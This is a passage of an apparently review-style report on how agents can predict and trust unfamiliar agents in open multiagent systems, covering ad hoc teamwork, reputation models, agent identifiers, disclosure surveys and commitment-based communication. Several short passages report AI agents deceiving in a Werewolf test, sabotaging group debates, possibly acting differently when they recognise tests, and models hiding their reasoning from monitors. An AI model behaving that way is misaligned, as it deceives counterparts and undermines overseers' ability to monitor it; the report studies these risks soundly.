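In an open system, partners may also leave halfway through a task. *PLATO* (2026) distinguishes this from two other kinds of change: tasks can appear or disappear, and an agent that stays can acquire new goals, preferences or abilities. It handles changes in which agents and tasks are present but leaves changes within an agent for future work, so it would still have trouble when a wholesaler gives its robot new instructions.

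An agent in a team whose members come and go has to predict whether the others will be there before it predicts what they will do. In *Scalable Decision-Theoretic Planning in Open and Typed Multiagent Systems*, Eck, Shah and colleagues (2020) study robots that fight wildfires, cannot communicate, and must sometimes leave to refill their tanks. If a robot relies on another that has left, it may put too little water on a fire.

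Tracking each robot's presence separately is impractical. With 40 other robots, each present or absent, it multiplies the number of possible situations by 2⁴⁰, or about 1.1 trillion. Eck and colleagues avoid this by including presence in the model of each robot, so that the size of the problem grows only in proportion to the number of robots. They also count only how many robots of each kind take each action. Fifty robots with four options each have 4⁵⁰ possible combinations of actions, or about 10³⁰, but if the robots are all of one kind, there are only 23,426 sets of counts.

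Like an opinion pollster, the planner saves further effort by modelling a sample of the robots in detail and assuming that the rest behave in the same proportions. To get within 10 percentage points of the true proportion with 95 per cent confidence, it must model 34 of 50 robots, or 18 if an error of 20 points is acceptable. The saving is larger in bigger groups. By the same formula, about 97 robots would be enough to represent 5,000 with a 10-point margin. But these margins cover only sampling error. If the planner's models of the sampled robots are wrong, it will extend the mistake to all the others. Eck and colleagues let robots leave and return but do not let new ones join.

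The graph-based policy learning method that Arrasy Rahman and colleagues introduced in *Towards Open Ad Hoc Teamwork Using Graph-based Policy Learning* (2020) allows new agents to join the team. It represents the team as a graph with one node for each agent present. One neural network predicts the teammates' actions. Another estimates the value of each combination of actions by adding up a term for every agent and a term for every pair. For each of its own possible actions, the learner averages these values, weighted by the predicted probabilities of its teammates' actions, and then picks the action with the highest average. A team of five has 5 individual terms and 10 pair terms. If a sixth agent joins, the same networks calculate 6 and 15 without retraining. *A General Learning Framework for Open Ad Hoc Teamwork* (2022) attributes the method's advantage over its competitors mainly to the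 estimates for combinations of actions.

Evaluating agents in pairs may not be enough if three robots have to surround something together. Li and colleagues' HOLA (Hypergraphic Open-ended Learning Algorithm) therefore evaluates whole groups during training. It also trains the learner more often with partners that contribute less to their groups. If three partners contribute 2, 4 and 4 points, they are selected with probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. Villin and colleagues similarly emphasise difficult partners, but they judge difficulty by how badly the learner does with a partner, while HOLA uses the partner's own contribution.

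Li and colleagues tested HOLA with drones and four-legged robots that must work together to corner targets twice as fast as they are. With two unfamiliar drones as partners and team membership fixed, HOLA succeeded in 82 per cent of runs, compared with 72 per cent for the next best method and at most 40 per cent for methods that train one fixed team. When the obstacles were also new, HOLA's success rate fell to 44 per cent, against 42.7 per cent for the next best method, a difference of two runs in 150.

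HOLA did better in the tests where teammates joined or left during the chase. With drones, its capture rate was about 73 per cent in a familiar layout and 85 per cent in unfamiliar ones, compared with 60 and 73 per cent for self-play. The unfamiliar layouts had three obstacles instead of one, which made targets easier to corner, so the higher rates don't show that HOLA works better in unfamiliar layouts. With four-legged robots, its capture rates were 57.2 and 62.6 per cent, but it collided in 39.6 and 33.0 per cent of runs. The policies also worked on real robots without further training, but they relied on a camera system to track every robot's position and a central computer to send the commands, which two robots from rival companies would probably not have.

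An agent may also learn badly if its training credits it only for what its own team achieves. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *An Axiomatic Framework for Reinforcement Learning in Open Multi-Agent Systems*, divide a team's results into those from cooperation among the agents the designer controls and those from teamwork that involves outsiders. Suppose the warehouse robot can unload 4 pallets an hour alone, the stranger 3, and the two together 10. The first part is the warehouse robot's 4 pallets. The second is the other 6, which are the stranger's 3 and the 3 extra that come from working together. The Shapley value, a standard rule for dividing joint results, splits the extra pallets equally, so the warehouse robot is credited with 5.5 pallets and the stranger with 4.5.

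Wang and colleagues built the properties that define this rule into existing learning methods. Agents then learned faster and worked better with unfamiliar partners in benchmark games. The division gives the warehouse robot a reason to cooperate with the stranger, but the robot still has to work out what the stranger will do.

### When interests conflict

*Learning When to Cooperate Under Heterogeneous Goals* (2026) notes that the vast majority of work on ad hoc teamwork gives every agent the same reward. This is reasonable for unloading a lorry but not for haggling over what is on it. Suppose the manufacturer needs ten pallets by Thursday, and the wholesaler's agent promises to deliver them. The buyer can rely on the promise or pay more at a local dealer that has the cardboard in stock. The manufacturer's gain or loss per pallet, in euros, is:

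| | Wholesaler delivers on time | Wholesaler delivers late |
|---|---|---|
| Buy from the wholesaler | 50 | −100 |
| Buy from the local dealer | 10 | 10 |

A buyer that follows the maximin rule chooses the action with the best worst case. It buys from the dealer and gains 10 whatever the wholesaler does, so it needs no forecast. A buyer that plays a best response to its forecast chooses the action with the highest expected gain. If p is the probability that the wholesaler delivers on time, buying from the wholesaler has an expected gain of 50p − 100(1 − p), or 150p − 100. This exceeds the gain of 10 from the dealer only when p is above 110/150, or about 0.73.

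Suppose the wholesaler has kept nine of its last ten promises. A forecast of 0.9 is well above the threshold, and it makes the wholesaler worth 35 euros a pallet. But ten promises are little evidence. Even if the wholesaler's behaviour is steady, its true rate could be as low as about 0.56. The buyer can limit the damage by splitting its order. The table shows the manufacturer's total gain, assuming that the wholesaler's pallets all arrive on time or all arrive late:

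| Pallets from the wholesaler | Worst case | Average if p = 0.9 | Average if p = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 2 | −120 | 150 | 60 |
| 5 | −450 | 225 | 0 |
| 10 | −1,000 | 350 | −100 |

Each pallet from the wholesaler adds 25 euros to the average if the forecast is right and takes 110 euros off the worst case. The number of pallets to buy therefore depends on both the forecast and how large a loss the manufacturer can bear.

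Another compromise is to allow for the model being wrong. In a restricted Nash response, which *Safe Equilibrium* (2022) describes, an agent assumes that its opponent follows the model with some probability and otherwise does whatever harms the agent most. If the buyer gives its forecast of 0.9 a weight of w and expects a late delivery otherwise, the wholesaler is worth 35w − 100(1 − w) per pallet. The wholesaler is then better than the dealer only if w is above about 0.81. *Safe Equilibrium* reports that, with suitable weights, this can make an agent much less exploitable while only slightly reducing its profit from an opponent's mistakes.

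Researchers have studied this trade-off most in games where one side's gain is the other's loss. *Bayesian Opponent Exploitation in Imperfect-Information Games* (2016) explains that a two-player game of this kind has a value, which each player can guarantee on average by playing an equilibrium strategy. In the delivery game, the seller packs one of two pallets short and the buyer can weigh only one. The game's value is zero, and the buyer guarantees it by choosing a pallet at random. But if the seller has shorted the front pallet a thousand times in a row, it seems foolish for the buyer to keep choosing at random.

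*Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) defines safe opponent exploitation as trying to profit from an opponent's mistakes while still guaranteeing at least the value of the game. This is impossible in the delivery game, because a buyer that weighs the front pallet more than half the time loses on average if the seller switches to the back. Sam Ganzfried and Tuomas Sandholm showed that safe exploitation requires "gifts", which are mistakes that lower the opponent's payoff even against an equilibrium strategy. For example, if the seller accidentally pays the 10 euros in compensation before the buyer has weighed anything, the buyer can stake that money on its next forecast and still be sure of breaking even overall.

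The buyer might instead wait for clear evidence. *Nonparametric Strategy Test* (2023) proposes playing an equilibrium strategy at first and exploiting the opponent only if a statistical test shows that the opponent is not playing one. This prevents the buyer from acting on a pattern that is probably due to chance, but a seller can create a real pattern to mislead the buyer. While the buyer weighs pallets at random, the seller breaks even on average whatever it does. It can therefore short the front pallet twenty times, wait for the buyer to start weighing only that one, and then short the back one.

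An agent may also not know an exact equilibrium strategy. Jeary and Turrini point out that programs can only approximate one in large games such as no-limit Texas hold'em poker. They therefore set the floor at the worst result that the program's own strategy allows, instead of the value of the game. This floor is lower but still definite.

In bargaining, the maximin choice can be poor. In the round-ten example, with the prices at 95 and 100 euros, a buyer that would pay up to 105 is sure to gain at least 5 by conceding. Holding might leave it with nothing, so a maximin buyer always concedes. Once the seller learns this, it can hold every week and sell at 100, which leaves the buyer with a gain of only 5.

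### Rules that make prediction less necessary

Changing the rules can sometimes remove the need for a forecast. Suppose the wholesaler auctions a pallet that the manufacturer values at 105 euros. In an ordinary sealed-bid auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid, so the manufacturer's best bid depends on what the others bid. If the highest rival bid is equally likely to be anywhere from 65 to 105 euros, the manufacturer should bid 85. If the range is 85 to 105, it should bid 95.

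In a second-price auction, which the economist William Vickrey analysed in 1961, the highest bidder still wins but pays the second-highest bid. The buyer's gain from three possible bids is then:

| Highest rival bid | Buyer bids 90 | Buyer bids 105 | Buyer bids 115 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| 95 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| 110 | 0 | 0 | −5 |

Bidding 105, the true value, is never worse for the buyer than bidding any other amount, because the bid determines whether the buyer wins but not what it pays. A lower bid only makes it miss some profitable purchases, and a higher bid only makes it win some at a loss. The buyer doesn't need to know how many rivals there are, who built them or whether they are rational.

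The manufacturer could use the same idea to avoid haggling. It could invite several wholesalers to make sealed offers, buy from the cheapest, and pay the second-lowest price. A wholesaler that will not sell below 90 euros then does best to ask for 90. The buyer's agent would learn the figure it has spent months trying to infer, but would pay somewhat more.

This works only if the bidder knows what the pallet is worth to it and that value doesn't depend on what the other bidders know (economists call these private values). The bidders must also not collude, and they must trust whoever runs the auction. If the offers are 88 and 97 euros, a dishonest manufacturer could claim that the second was 89. When the auction is repeated, revealing its lowest price can hurt a wholesaler, because the manufacturer may use this week's price as a ceiling next week. The rule also doesn't indicate whether the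 winner will deliver on time.

### Narrower agents or shared governance

A company that sends an agent into an open system has to decide how much to trust agents that no rule fully constrains. Reid and colleagues advise it to assume that any other agent may be hostile, even if it seems cooperative at first. They reason that evidence of trustworthiness takes many interactions to build up, and that a hostile agent can easily manipulate that evidence.

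Reid and colleagues also cite experiments in which language models were poor at spotting hostile agents. In WOLF, a test based on the party game Werewolf, agents in the deceiving role won 70 per cent of games, although the game is roughly balanced for competent human players. In other experiments, one persuasive saboteur in a group debate lowered the group's accuracy by 10 to 40 percentage points. Reid and colleagues attribute part of this weakness to training that makes models cooperative. The weakness is a problem for ad hoc teamwork, which starts by assuming goodwill. If the unloading robot drops a pallet, the warehouse robot may be unable to tell whether its partner did so by accident or on purpose.

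According to Reid and colleagues, a company that still wants to take part has two main options. One is to narrow what its agent can do. The company gives the agent few tools, a specific goal and fixed procedures, requires messages in a set format, and has testers play a hostile agent. For example, the manufacturer could let its agent buy only standard pallets, at no more than 105 euros each and no more than three a week, and pay only on delivery. A dishonest seller could then do little damage, even if the buyer's forecasts were useless. However, these limits make the agent much less useful. It could not order the ten pallets or accept an unusual but excellent offer without asking a person.

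The other option is to keep a general-purpose agent and join what Reid and colleagues call polycentric governance, in which several independent authorities maintain standards that agents adopt voluntarily. The agent connects to shared services, such as identity registries and reputation systems, looks for others that follow the same standards, and checks that they do. This would let the buyer deal with more sellers on more varied terms. But Reid and colleagues describe the necessary services as largely immature. The company doesn't control them, hostile agents can attack them, and they cover only the agents whose owners have chosen to join. Some services already exist, such as Mastercard's Agent Pay, which launched in Australia in January 2026 and lets a shop and the banks involved recognise that an agent is making a purchase. This helps the shop establish what kind of customer it is dealing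 with, but it doesn't show a buyer whether a seller will keep its promises.

Companies that join still need limits. Reid and colleagues advise them to keep treating other agents as untrusted and to cap how much their own agents can stake. If the manufacturer allowed two pallets per unfamiliar wholesaler, a late delivery would cost it at most 200 euros. But to fill an order for ten pallets without the local dealer, its agent would have to find five wholesalers and try to predict how each would behave.

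## What can reputation and disclosure reveal about an unknown agent?

The manufacturer's agent now has to choose among wholesalers it has barely dealt with, and it can't spend a year finding out which of them keep their promises. Other buyers may already know, and the wholesalers could describe their own agents. Either source can replace some direct observation if the buyer has reason to believe it.

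### Four sources of evidence

Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, present FIRE, a model for estimating how well an agent will perform. The estimate, called a trust value, is the rating that the agent will probably earn next time, from −1 for the worst performance to +1 for the best. The buyer can keep separate ratings for separate matters, such as punctuality and quality. FIRE combines four sources:

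- The buyer's own experience. It rates each delivery and, by default, keeps its last ten ratings of each seller.
- The seller's role. The manufacturer can write rules such as "sellers usually do slightly worse than they promise", and state how strongly it believes each one.
- Witnesses. The buyer asks agents it knows for their ratings of the seller. Any that have none refer it to others that might.
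- Certified references. The seller collects digitally signed ratings from its customers and shows them on request, as a job applicant would. It can leave out the bad ones, so references probably make it look better than it is.

For each source, the trust value is a weighted average of the ratings:

T = Σ ωᵢvᵢ / Σ ωᵢ

Here vᵢ is a rating and ωᵢ is its weight. A new rating has a weight of 1, and in the default settings the weight halves every five rounds. A rule's weight is the strength of the owner's belief in it. FIRE also calculates how reliable each trust value is. With the default settings, the formula is

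ρ = (1 − 0.5^S)(1 − D/2)

where S is the sum of the weights and D is the weighted average distance between the ratings and T. Reliability therefore rises with the amount of recent evidence and falls when the ratings disagree. Finally, FIRE averages the four trust values, weighting each by its reliability times a coefficient that the owner can set. The defaults are 2 for own experience and for roles, 1 for witnesses and 0.5 for references.

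Suppose one round is one week, and the buyer wants to know whether a seller will deliver on time. The seller delivered late five weeks ago and on time this week. The manufacturer's rule gives sellers in general a rating of −0.2, with a strength of 0.3. This week, two witnesses reported late deliveries and one reported an on-time delivery. The seller has also shown three perfect references from this week.

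| Source | Trust value | Reliability | Coefficient | Weight in the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own experience | 0.33 | 0.36 | 2 | 0.72 |
| Role | −0.20 | 0.19 | 2 | 0.38 |
| Witnesses | −0.33 | 0.49 | 1 | 0.49 |
| References | 1.00 | 0.88 | 0.5 | 0.44 |

The overall trust value is 0.22. If +1 means always on time and −1 means always late, this corresponds to a probability of on-time delivery of (1 + 0.22)/2, or 0.61. In the earlier example, the buyer needed a probability above about 0.73 to prefer the wholesaler to the local dealer, so it should buy from the dealer. The references have the smallest coefficient, but without them the trust value would be very close to zero. Their agreement raises their reliability score in the formula, even though they agree because the seller picked them.

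### FIRE in simulation

Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers, of which 10 were good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 erratic. Each interaction was worth between −10 and 10 to the consumer. One group of 500 consumers chose providers with FIRE, and another used SPORAS, an older system that keeps a single central reputation for each provider. By their tenth interaction, the FIRE group gained an average of 5.53 and the SPORAS group 3.62. SPORAS used more ratings, averaging 15.55 per evaluation after ten rounds, compared with 3.28 for FIRE. But service quality fell with distance from the provider, so a distant consumer's rating could be misleading, and FIRE gave more weight to a consumer's own experience.

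References were especially useful to newcomers. Consumers that used only their own experience and witnesses gained 2.57 in their tenth interaction, while those that also used references gained 5.89. In another test, each provider had a 2 per cent chance per round of switching to a different quality level. FIRE's average gain stayed around 4, while SPORAS did no better than choosing at random.

These results show that FIRE helps consumers choose among many providers, which is easier than forecasting what one provider will do. The results also depend on all agents sharing their ratings willingly and honestly, which Huynh and colleagues acknowledge is unrealistic for an open system.

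### Lies, new names and betrayal

In the example above, suppose ten more witnesses each report an on-time delivery that never happened. The overall trust value rises from 0.22 to 0.49, which corresponds to a probability of 0.75. This is just enough for the buyer to choose the wholesaler over the dealer.

One defence is to check witnesses against later experience. A buyer using TRAVOS, a model that Huynh and colleagues review, records each interaction as a success or a failure and asks witnesses only when it has too little evidence of its own. After dealing with the seller, the buyer compares each witness's report with what happened and gives less weight in future to witnesses whose reports fit badly. This can't protect the buyer the first time it hears from a witness, and a witness can earn credibility with many true reports before telling one profitable lie. Radu Jurca and Boi Faltings instead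 proposed paying for reports so that dishonest witnesses gradually lose money. Their scheme allows only reports of "cooperated" or "cheated", and may not work with finer ratings.

The ten false witnesses may also all belong to the seller. Creating many identities to gain influence is called a Sybil attack, and it takes little effort when each identity is just another copy of a program. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) cites a US fraud case in which one person generated music with software and set up fake accounts to stream it, costing Spotify millions of dollars. If every account had to belong to an identified person or company, the buyer could count the ten reports as one. That would not help against ten real companies that have agreed to lie for one another. According to *Tackling Challenges of Robustness Measures for Autonomous Agent Collaboration* (Jin,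 Kannengießer and colleagues), malicious agents are more dangerous when they work together because they can pool resources and coordinate their attacks.

A seller with a bad record can also drop its name and return under a new one. SPORAS discourages this by giving newcomers the lowest possible reputation, so nobody gains by starting again. But an honest new wholesaler then looks the same as a cheat with a new name, and few buyers will give it the orders it needs to earn ratings. Huynh and colleagues suggest that a newcomer join a scheme that vouches for its members, such as a manufacturer's list of authorised dealers. Buyers can then trust the newcomer because of its role until it has a record.

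The hardest case is a seller that behaves well in order to cheat later, because its record is accurate until it cheats. Suppose it delivers on time for ten weeks and then delivers late. With FIRE's default settings, the trust value from the buyer's own experience falls from 1 to 0.65, which corresponds to a 0.83 chance that the next delivery is on time, so the buyer would still choose this seller over the dealer. A second late delivery in a row would lower the probability to 0.68, below the threshold. The eBay system that Huynh and colleagues describe reacts even more slowly, because it adds up six months of ratings of −1, 0 or +1. After 26 good weeks, one late delivery would lower the seller's score from 26 to 24.

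Giving recent ratings more weight limits how often the seller can cheat, but not how much it can take the first time. If honest trade earns the seller 10 euros a week, its reputation is worth about 500 euros over 50 weeks. A buyer that trusts this record and pays 1,000 euros in advance for ten pallets gives the seller a reason to keep the money. This is one way hostile agents can manipulate behavioural evidence, as Reid and colleagues warn. The buyer is safer if it never stakes more than the seller would lose by cheating, but it can't calculate that amount without knowing whether the seller can come back under another name.

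### When the agent behind the name changes

Other buyers' ratings describe the agent they dealt with, but the wholesaler may have changed that agent's model or instructions since then. Versions of one developer's models differed greatly in Gray Swan's tests, so such a change could make the agent much better or much worse than its record.

Parts of an agent's record may still apply after its model changes. For example, whether a wholesaler delivers cardboard on time depends largely on its lorries and staff, which stay the same. The model and its instructions have much more influence on whether the agent promises deliveries that the warehouse can't make. A buyer that rates deliveries and promises separately can keep the delivery ratings after an upgrade and discount the ratings for promises.

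To do this, the buyer has to know that something has changed. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) proposes a two-part identifier. One part identifies the system and changes whenever the underlying model does. A fine-tuned version, one that somebody has trained further, also gets a new system identifier, linked to the original. The other part identifies the instance, which roughly corresponds to one user's conversation with the system. Instances need their own identifiers because two copies of the same system can behave differently if they have different instructions or if an attacker has hijacked one of them.

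New instructions would not change the system identifier under this scheme, so the buyer could still miss the most common kind of change. And if buyers treated every upgraded agent as a newcomer, a wholesaler with a good record would have a reason to hide its upgrades or keep using an old model.

### What developers could disclose

The most basic disclosure is who answers for the agent. Chan and colleagues (2025) call this identity binding: someone verifies the identity of a person or company, then links it to the agent or its actions, much as a number plate links a car to its keeper. The name need not be public, because an intermediary could hold it and release it only if something goes wrong. Identity binding gives the company behind a seller's agent more to lose if the agent cheats, but it doesn't tell the buyer what the agent will do next.

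A developer could also disclose the exact model version, past incidents, test results, the tools the agent can use, and which decisions it may make without a human. Permissions can be particularly useful for prediction because they rule actions out. If the seller's agent can't promise delivery dates without approval from the warehouse, the buyer has more reason to trust the dates it promises. Some of this information could go in Agent Cards, which agents using the A2A protocol use to describe themselves.

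Most of these facts don't single out one agent, because thousands may run on the same model with the same tools. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (2026) calls such attributes partial identifiers and uses a cryptographic identifier to tell individual agents apart. Under its proposal, agents can also reveal only some of their attributes, depending on who is asking. The wholesaler could then prove that its agent has permission to sell cardboard without revealing the lowest price the agent may accept.

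The buyer also has to know that a description is genuine. Chan and colleagues (2024) describe three attacks. An attacker may alter the description on its way to the buyer, forge one in a trusted developer's name, or attach a genuine description to a different agent. Encrypted connections and digital signatures can deal with the first two. Preventing the third requires a secure link between the description and each of the agent's messages.

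Even a genuine description may be wrong. As of April 2024, OpenAI had released several new versions of GPT-4 without updating the system card, the document that describes the model and its safety tests. Outside certifiers could check such documents, but they can fail too. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Benjamin Edelman found in 2009 that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than others. One likely reason is that sites people would otherwise distrust benefit most from a certificate.

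Disclosure can also expose an agent to attack. A seller that knows which model the buyer uses can look for messages known to manipulate that model. Buyer and seller might each prefer to know the other's model while hiding their own.

### What developers do disclose

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026), the most recent large survey of disclosure, covers public information on 30 widely used general-purpose agents as of the end of 2025. The companies had four weeks to correct this information, but only four gave substantive comments.

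| Disclosure | Agents out of 30 |
|---|---|
| No documented practice of disclosing by default that they are AI | 21 |
| Publish stable identifying strings and internet addresses | 7 |
| Sign their web requests cryptographically | 1 |
| Have a system card for the agent itself, as well as its model | 4 |
| Disclose no results of internal safety tests | 25 |
| Have no public information about third-party testing | 23 |
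| Are fully closed source | 23 |

Six agents identified themselves to websites as ordinary Chrome browsers and used home or local internet addresses, which made them look like human visitors. Only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent signed its requests. A website can check the signature against a published key to confirm where a request came from, but the signature doesn't reveal the user's instructions.

Disclosure was also poor among the most autonomous agents. The project's website, AI Agent Index (2025), lists 13 agents with the highest levels of autonomy, and developers disclosed any safety evaluations of the whole agent for only four of them.

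The survey records only what companies published, so some companies may have run tests without publishing the results. It covers well-known products and excludes specialised agents, such as one built only to sell cardboard.

Sometimes the wholesaler could not disclose everything even if it wanted to. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which lets businesses build agents by filling in templates. HubSpot's software automatically selects one of OpenAI's models. The business can't inspect how that model behaves, and HubSpot can't foresee how each business will use its agent. A wholesaler that used Breeze could tell the buyer what it had typed into the template, but would have to rely on HubSpot and OpenAI for the rest.

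Some developers let people read their agents' reasoning, but that reasoning is becoming less informative. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that frontier models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows.

### Agents that can read each other's code

Suppose the wholesaler and the buyer both disclosed everything. In 2004 the game theorist Moshe Tennenholtz showed that two programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a prisoner's dilemma played only once. Say each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets 0. Ordinarily both would defect, because defecting earns more whatever the other player does.

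In Tennenholtz's version, each player submits a program that receives the text of both programs before it chooses. Suppose both submit "if the two texts are identical, cooperate; otherwise, defect". Both then get 3. A player that submits anything else makes the texts differ, so the other program defects and the player gets at most 1. Since neither player can gain by changing only its own program, the pair is what Tennenholtz called a program equilibrium. In other games too, programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player at least as much as it could guarantee itself.

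Neither program has to forecast anything, because comparing their texts is enough. But the method is fragile. If one programmer adds a blank line, both programs defect, and agents from different makers will almost never have identical code. In 2019, Caspar Oesterheld proposed a more tolerant program. It cooperates unconditionally with a small probability, and otherwise it simulates how the other program would act towards it and does the same. The unconditional cooperation stops two such programs from simulating each other forever, and they always end up cooperating, even if their makers wrote them differently.

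A wholesaler has good reason to refuse such a scheme, because its agent's code or instructions may reveal its lowest acceptable price. The two companies could give both programs to a third party that would report only whether the programs would cooperate, but they would have to find one they both trust with their secrets.

Reading the code may not reveal what the agent will do either. No general method can determine how every program will behave, and the billions of weights in a language model are far harder to interpret than Tennenholtz's one-line rule. Running a copy would be more useful, because 1,000 trials of the same situation would let the buyer estimate the seller's chance of conceding to within about three percentage points. That estimate would be wrong if the agent behaved differently in trials, for example because it recognised them as tests.

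The buyer must also be sure that the wholesaler is running the code it showed, since it could show one program and run another. Some computer chips can sign a record of the program they have loaded, but the buyer then has to trust the chip's maker. The record also doesn't cover any language model the program calls on another company's server, or the staff who have to load the lorry by Thursday.

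## Why would a shared language make agents more predictable?

The buyer can agree with the seller's agent beforehand on what their messages mean and which messages may follow which. This narrows what the seller's agent is likely to send next. It can also turn the agent's past messages into claims and promises that the buyer can check. These benefits don't require access to either agent's internals, but they depend on exactly what the two agents have agreed on.

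### Layers of agreement

| Layer | What the agents agree on | Example from the cardboard trade |
|---|---|---|
| Transport | How a message gets from one computer to another | The buyer's message reaches the wholesaler's server |
| Message format | Where each piece of information goes | Both programs can find the number labelled "price" |
| Ontology | What the terms mean | "Price" means euros per pallet, including tax |
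| Communicative act | What kind of move the message makes | "95" is an offer, and not a question about last week's price |
| Interaction protocol | Which messages may follow which | After an offer, the buyer accepts or rejects it |

The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA), a standards body that began work in 1996, kept these layers separate. Its messages have one field each for the act, the content, the ontology and the protocol. FIPA put the delivery details in an envelope around the message, so agents could change how they send messages without changing what the messages mean.

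Agents can agree on one layer of a language, such as the format of messages, and still disagree on the next, such as what the terms mean. Suppose a seller's agent sends a correctly formatted offer with a price of 100 euros. The price excludes a 20 per cent tax, which the buyer can't reclaim, but the buyer's agent assumes that the tax is included. The agent accepts because the buyer would pay up to 105 euros, but the invoice is for 120, an error that no check of the message format would have caught.

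The same misunderstanding makes the buyer's forecasts wrong. If the buyer works out that the seller will go down to 90 euros, it will expect a deal between 90 and 105. But the seller's lowest price with tax is 108, so no price suits both sides.

Agents can also mistake what kind of move a message is. Chopra, Christie and Singh (2025) point out in *Toolsuite for Implementing Multiagent Systems Based on Communication Protocols* that a "quote" may be the last trading price on a stock exchange or an offer to sell. Only the offer shows what the buyer can get now. According to *Beyond Message Passing* (2026), many current systems can exchange messages correctly without guaranteeing that the agents interpret them the same way.

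### KQML and FIPA-ACL

Early attempts to standardise meaning drew on speech act theory, a branch of philosophy that treats speaking as a way of acting. A football referee who calls a foul, for example, changes the state of the game, while a player who shouts the same word does not. *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) classifies the free text of language-model agents playing a game of deception into five kinds of speech act: asserting something, trying to get the hearer to act, committing oneself to a future action, expressing a mental state, and changing an institutional fact. The difference between asserting and committing matters to the cardboard buyer too, because "the pallet will be there on Thursday" may be an estimate or a promise.

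The first widely used language of this kind was KQML, the Knowledge Query and Manipulation Language, which came out of a US defence research programme around 1990. Every message has a label for the type of act it performs, such as "tell" or "ask". KQML treats each agent as a store of facts that other agents can query or add to, and it also lets agents send commands. Its designers at first described the acts only informally. Different projects then developed their own dialects, and agents from one project could not interpret messages from another.

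FIPA, an association of mostly companies and universities, tried to prevent this with exact definitions. Its *Communicative Act Library Specification* (FIPA, 2002) defines 22 acts for its agent communication language, FIPA-ACL, including "request", "propose", "agree" and "refuse". An agent has to support only "not-understood", but if it uses any of the others, it must follow the official definition.

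The definition of "inform", for an agent i that tells an agent j that φ is true, has two parts:

- Precondition: Bᵢφ ∧ ¬Bᵢ(Bifⱼφ ∨ Uifⱼφ)
- Intended effect: Bⱼφ

Bᵢφ means that i believes φ. Bifⱼφ means that j believes either φ or its opposite, and Uifⱼφ means that j is unsure but thinks one of the two more likely. Let i be the seller's agent, j the buyer's agent, and φ the statement that a lorry is free on Thursday. The seller's agent may send the message only if it believes that a lorry is free and does not believe that the buyer's agent already has a view on the matter. It sends the message to make the buyer's agent believe that a lorry is free. FIPA notes that this may not work, because the buyer's agent's reaction depends on how much it trusts the seller's agent.

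If the seller's agent obeys this rule, its message reveals one of its beliefs, which the buyer would otherwise have to infer from behaviour. Many of the other acts build on "inform". For instance, when the seller's agent "agrees" to deliver a pallet, it informs the buyer that it intends to do so.

### Beliefs that nobody can check

In 1998, while FIPA was still drafting its standard, the computer scientist Munindar Singh objected that rules about what an agent must believe when it sends a message are useless between agents that cannot see inside one another. Suppose the seller's agent informs the buyer that a lorry is free on Thursday, and none is. The agent broke the rule if it knew this, but complied if it was mistaken. The buyer cannot tell which happened, because it sees only the message and the missing lorry.

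Access to the code might not settle the question. Singh pointed out that most programs contain no list labelled "beliefs", and that two programs with identical lists could still behave differently because of the rest of their code. A designer could then make almost any agent compliant by describing it suitably in the documentation. Language models present the same difficulty, since their beliefs, if they have any, are spread over billions of weights.

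FIPA acknowledges in its specification that it has not solved the problem of testing whether an agent conforms to the definitions. The specification also excludes from its scope situations in which an agent might not want to be sincere, such as protecting confidential information, although every negotiation over price is such a situation.

Van Eijk and colleagues use a similar condition in their programming language for open systems, in which an agent can send only statements that follow from its own stored beliefs. The condition can work there because the language determines what an agent can do, but it offers no protection against a wholesaler whose agent is not written in that language.

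Singh also thought the rules were too strict for ordinary business. Suppose the two agents have agreed on 95 euros, and the seller's agent wants to close the deal formally by sending "so the price is 95". It knows that the buyer already believes this, so it can't send the message as a FIPA "inform". It can't use "confirm" either, because that requires the sender to believe that the receiver is uncertain.

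Promises are a particular problem because FIPA defines an intention as a goal that the agent keeps until it believes that it has achieved the goal or that the goal is unachievable. If the seller's agent agrees on Monday to deliver cardboard by Thursday, and concludes on Tuesday that it can't, it may drop the intention without violating the definition of "agree". If the cardboard hasn't arrived by the end of Thursday, the buyer can't tell whether the agent dropped the intention or the seller never meant to deliver.

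### Public commitments

Singh instead defined a message by its public consequences. Under this definition, a promise creates a commitment, an obligation of one agent to another that both can record. *Internalising Interaction Protocols as First-Class Programming Elements in Multi Agent Systems* (2017) explains that an independent observer who sees the messages can verify a commitment to do something, whereas verifying an intention requires knowledge of the agent's inner workings.

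In the usual notation, which *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering* (2012) sets out, C(x, y, r, u) means that the debtor x is committed to the creditor y to bring about the result u if the condition r comes to hold. The seller's agent might make this commitment on Monday:

C(seller, buyer, buyer pays 95 euros by Tuesday, seller delivers one pallet by Thursday)

King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, follow a similar commitment between a merchant and a customer through a set of states with deadlines. For the pallet, they would be:

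| Event | State of the commitment | What the seller owes |
|---|---|---|
| The seller's agent makes the offer on Monday | Created | A pallet by Thursday, if the buyer pays by Tuesday |
| The buyer pays on Tuesday | Detached | A pallet by Thursday, with no further condition |
| The pallet arrives on Thursday | Discharged | Nothing |
| Or: the buyer does not pay by Tuesday | Expired | Nothing |
| Or: the buyer pays, but no pallet arrives by Thursday | Violated | Whatever remedy the rules provide |

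Anyone with a dated record of these events can work out the state, whether the seller's agent was dishonest, mistaken or badly programmed. The commitment also names its debtor, and *Extend Commitment Protocols with Temporal Regulations* (2011) emphasises that this makes it clear who is liable for a violation. If the haulier is late, the wholesaler still owes the pallet. A careful seller's agent would therefore commit only to things it has enough control over.

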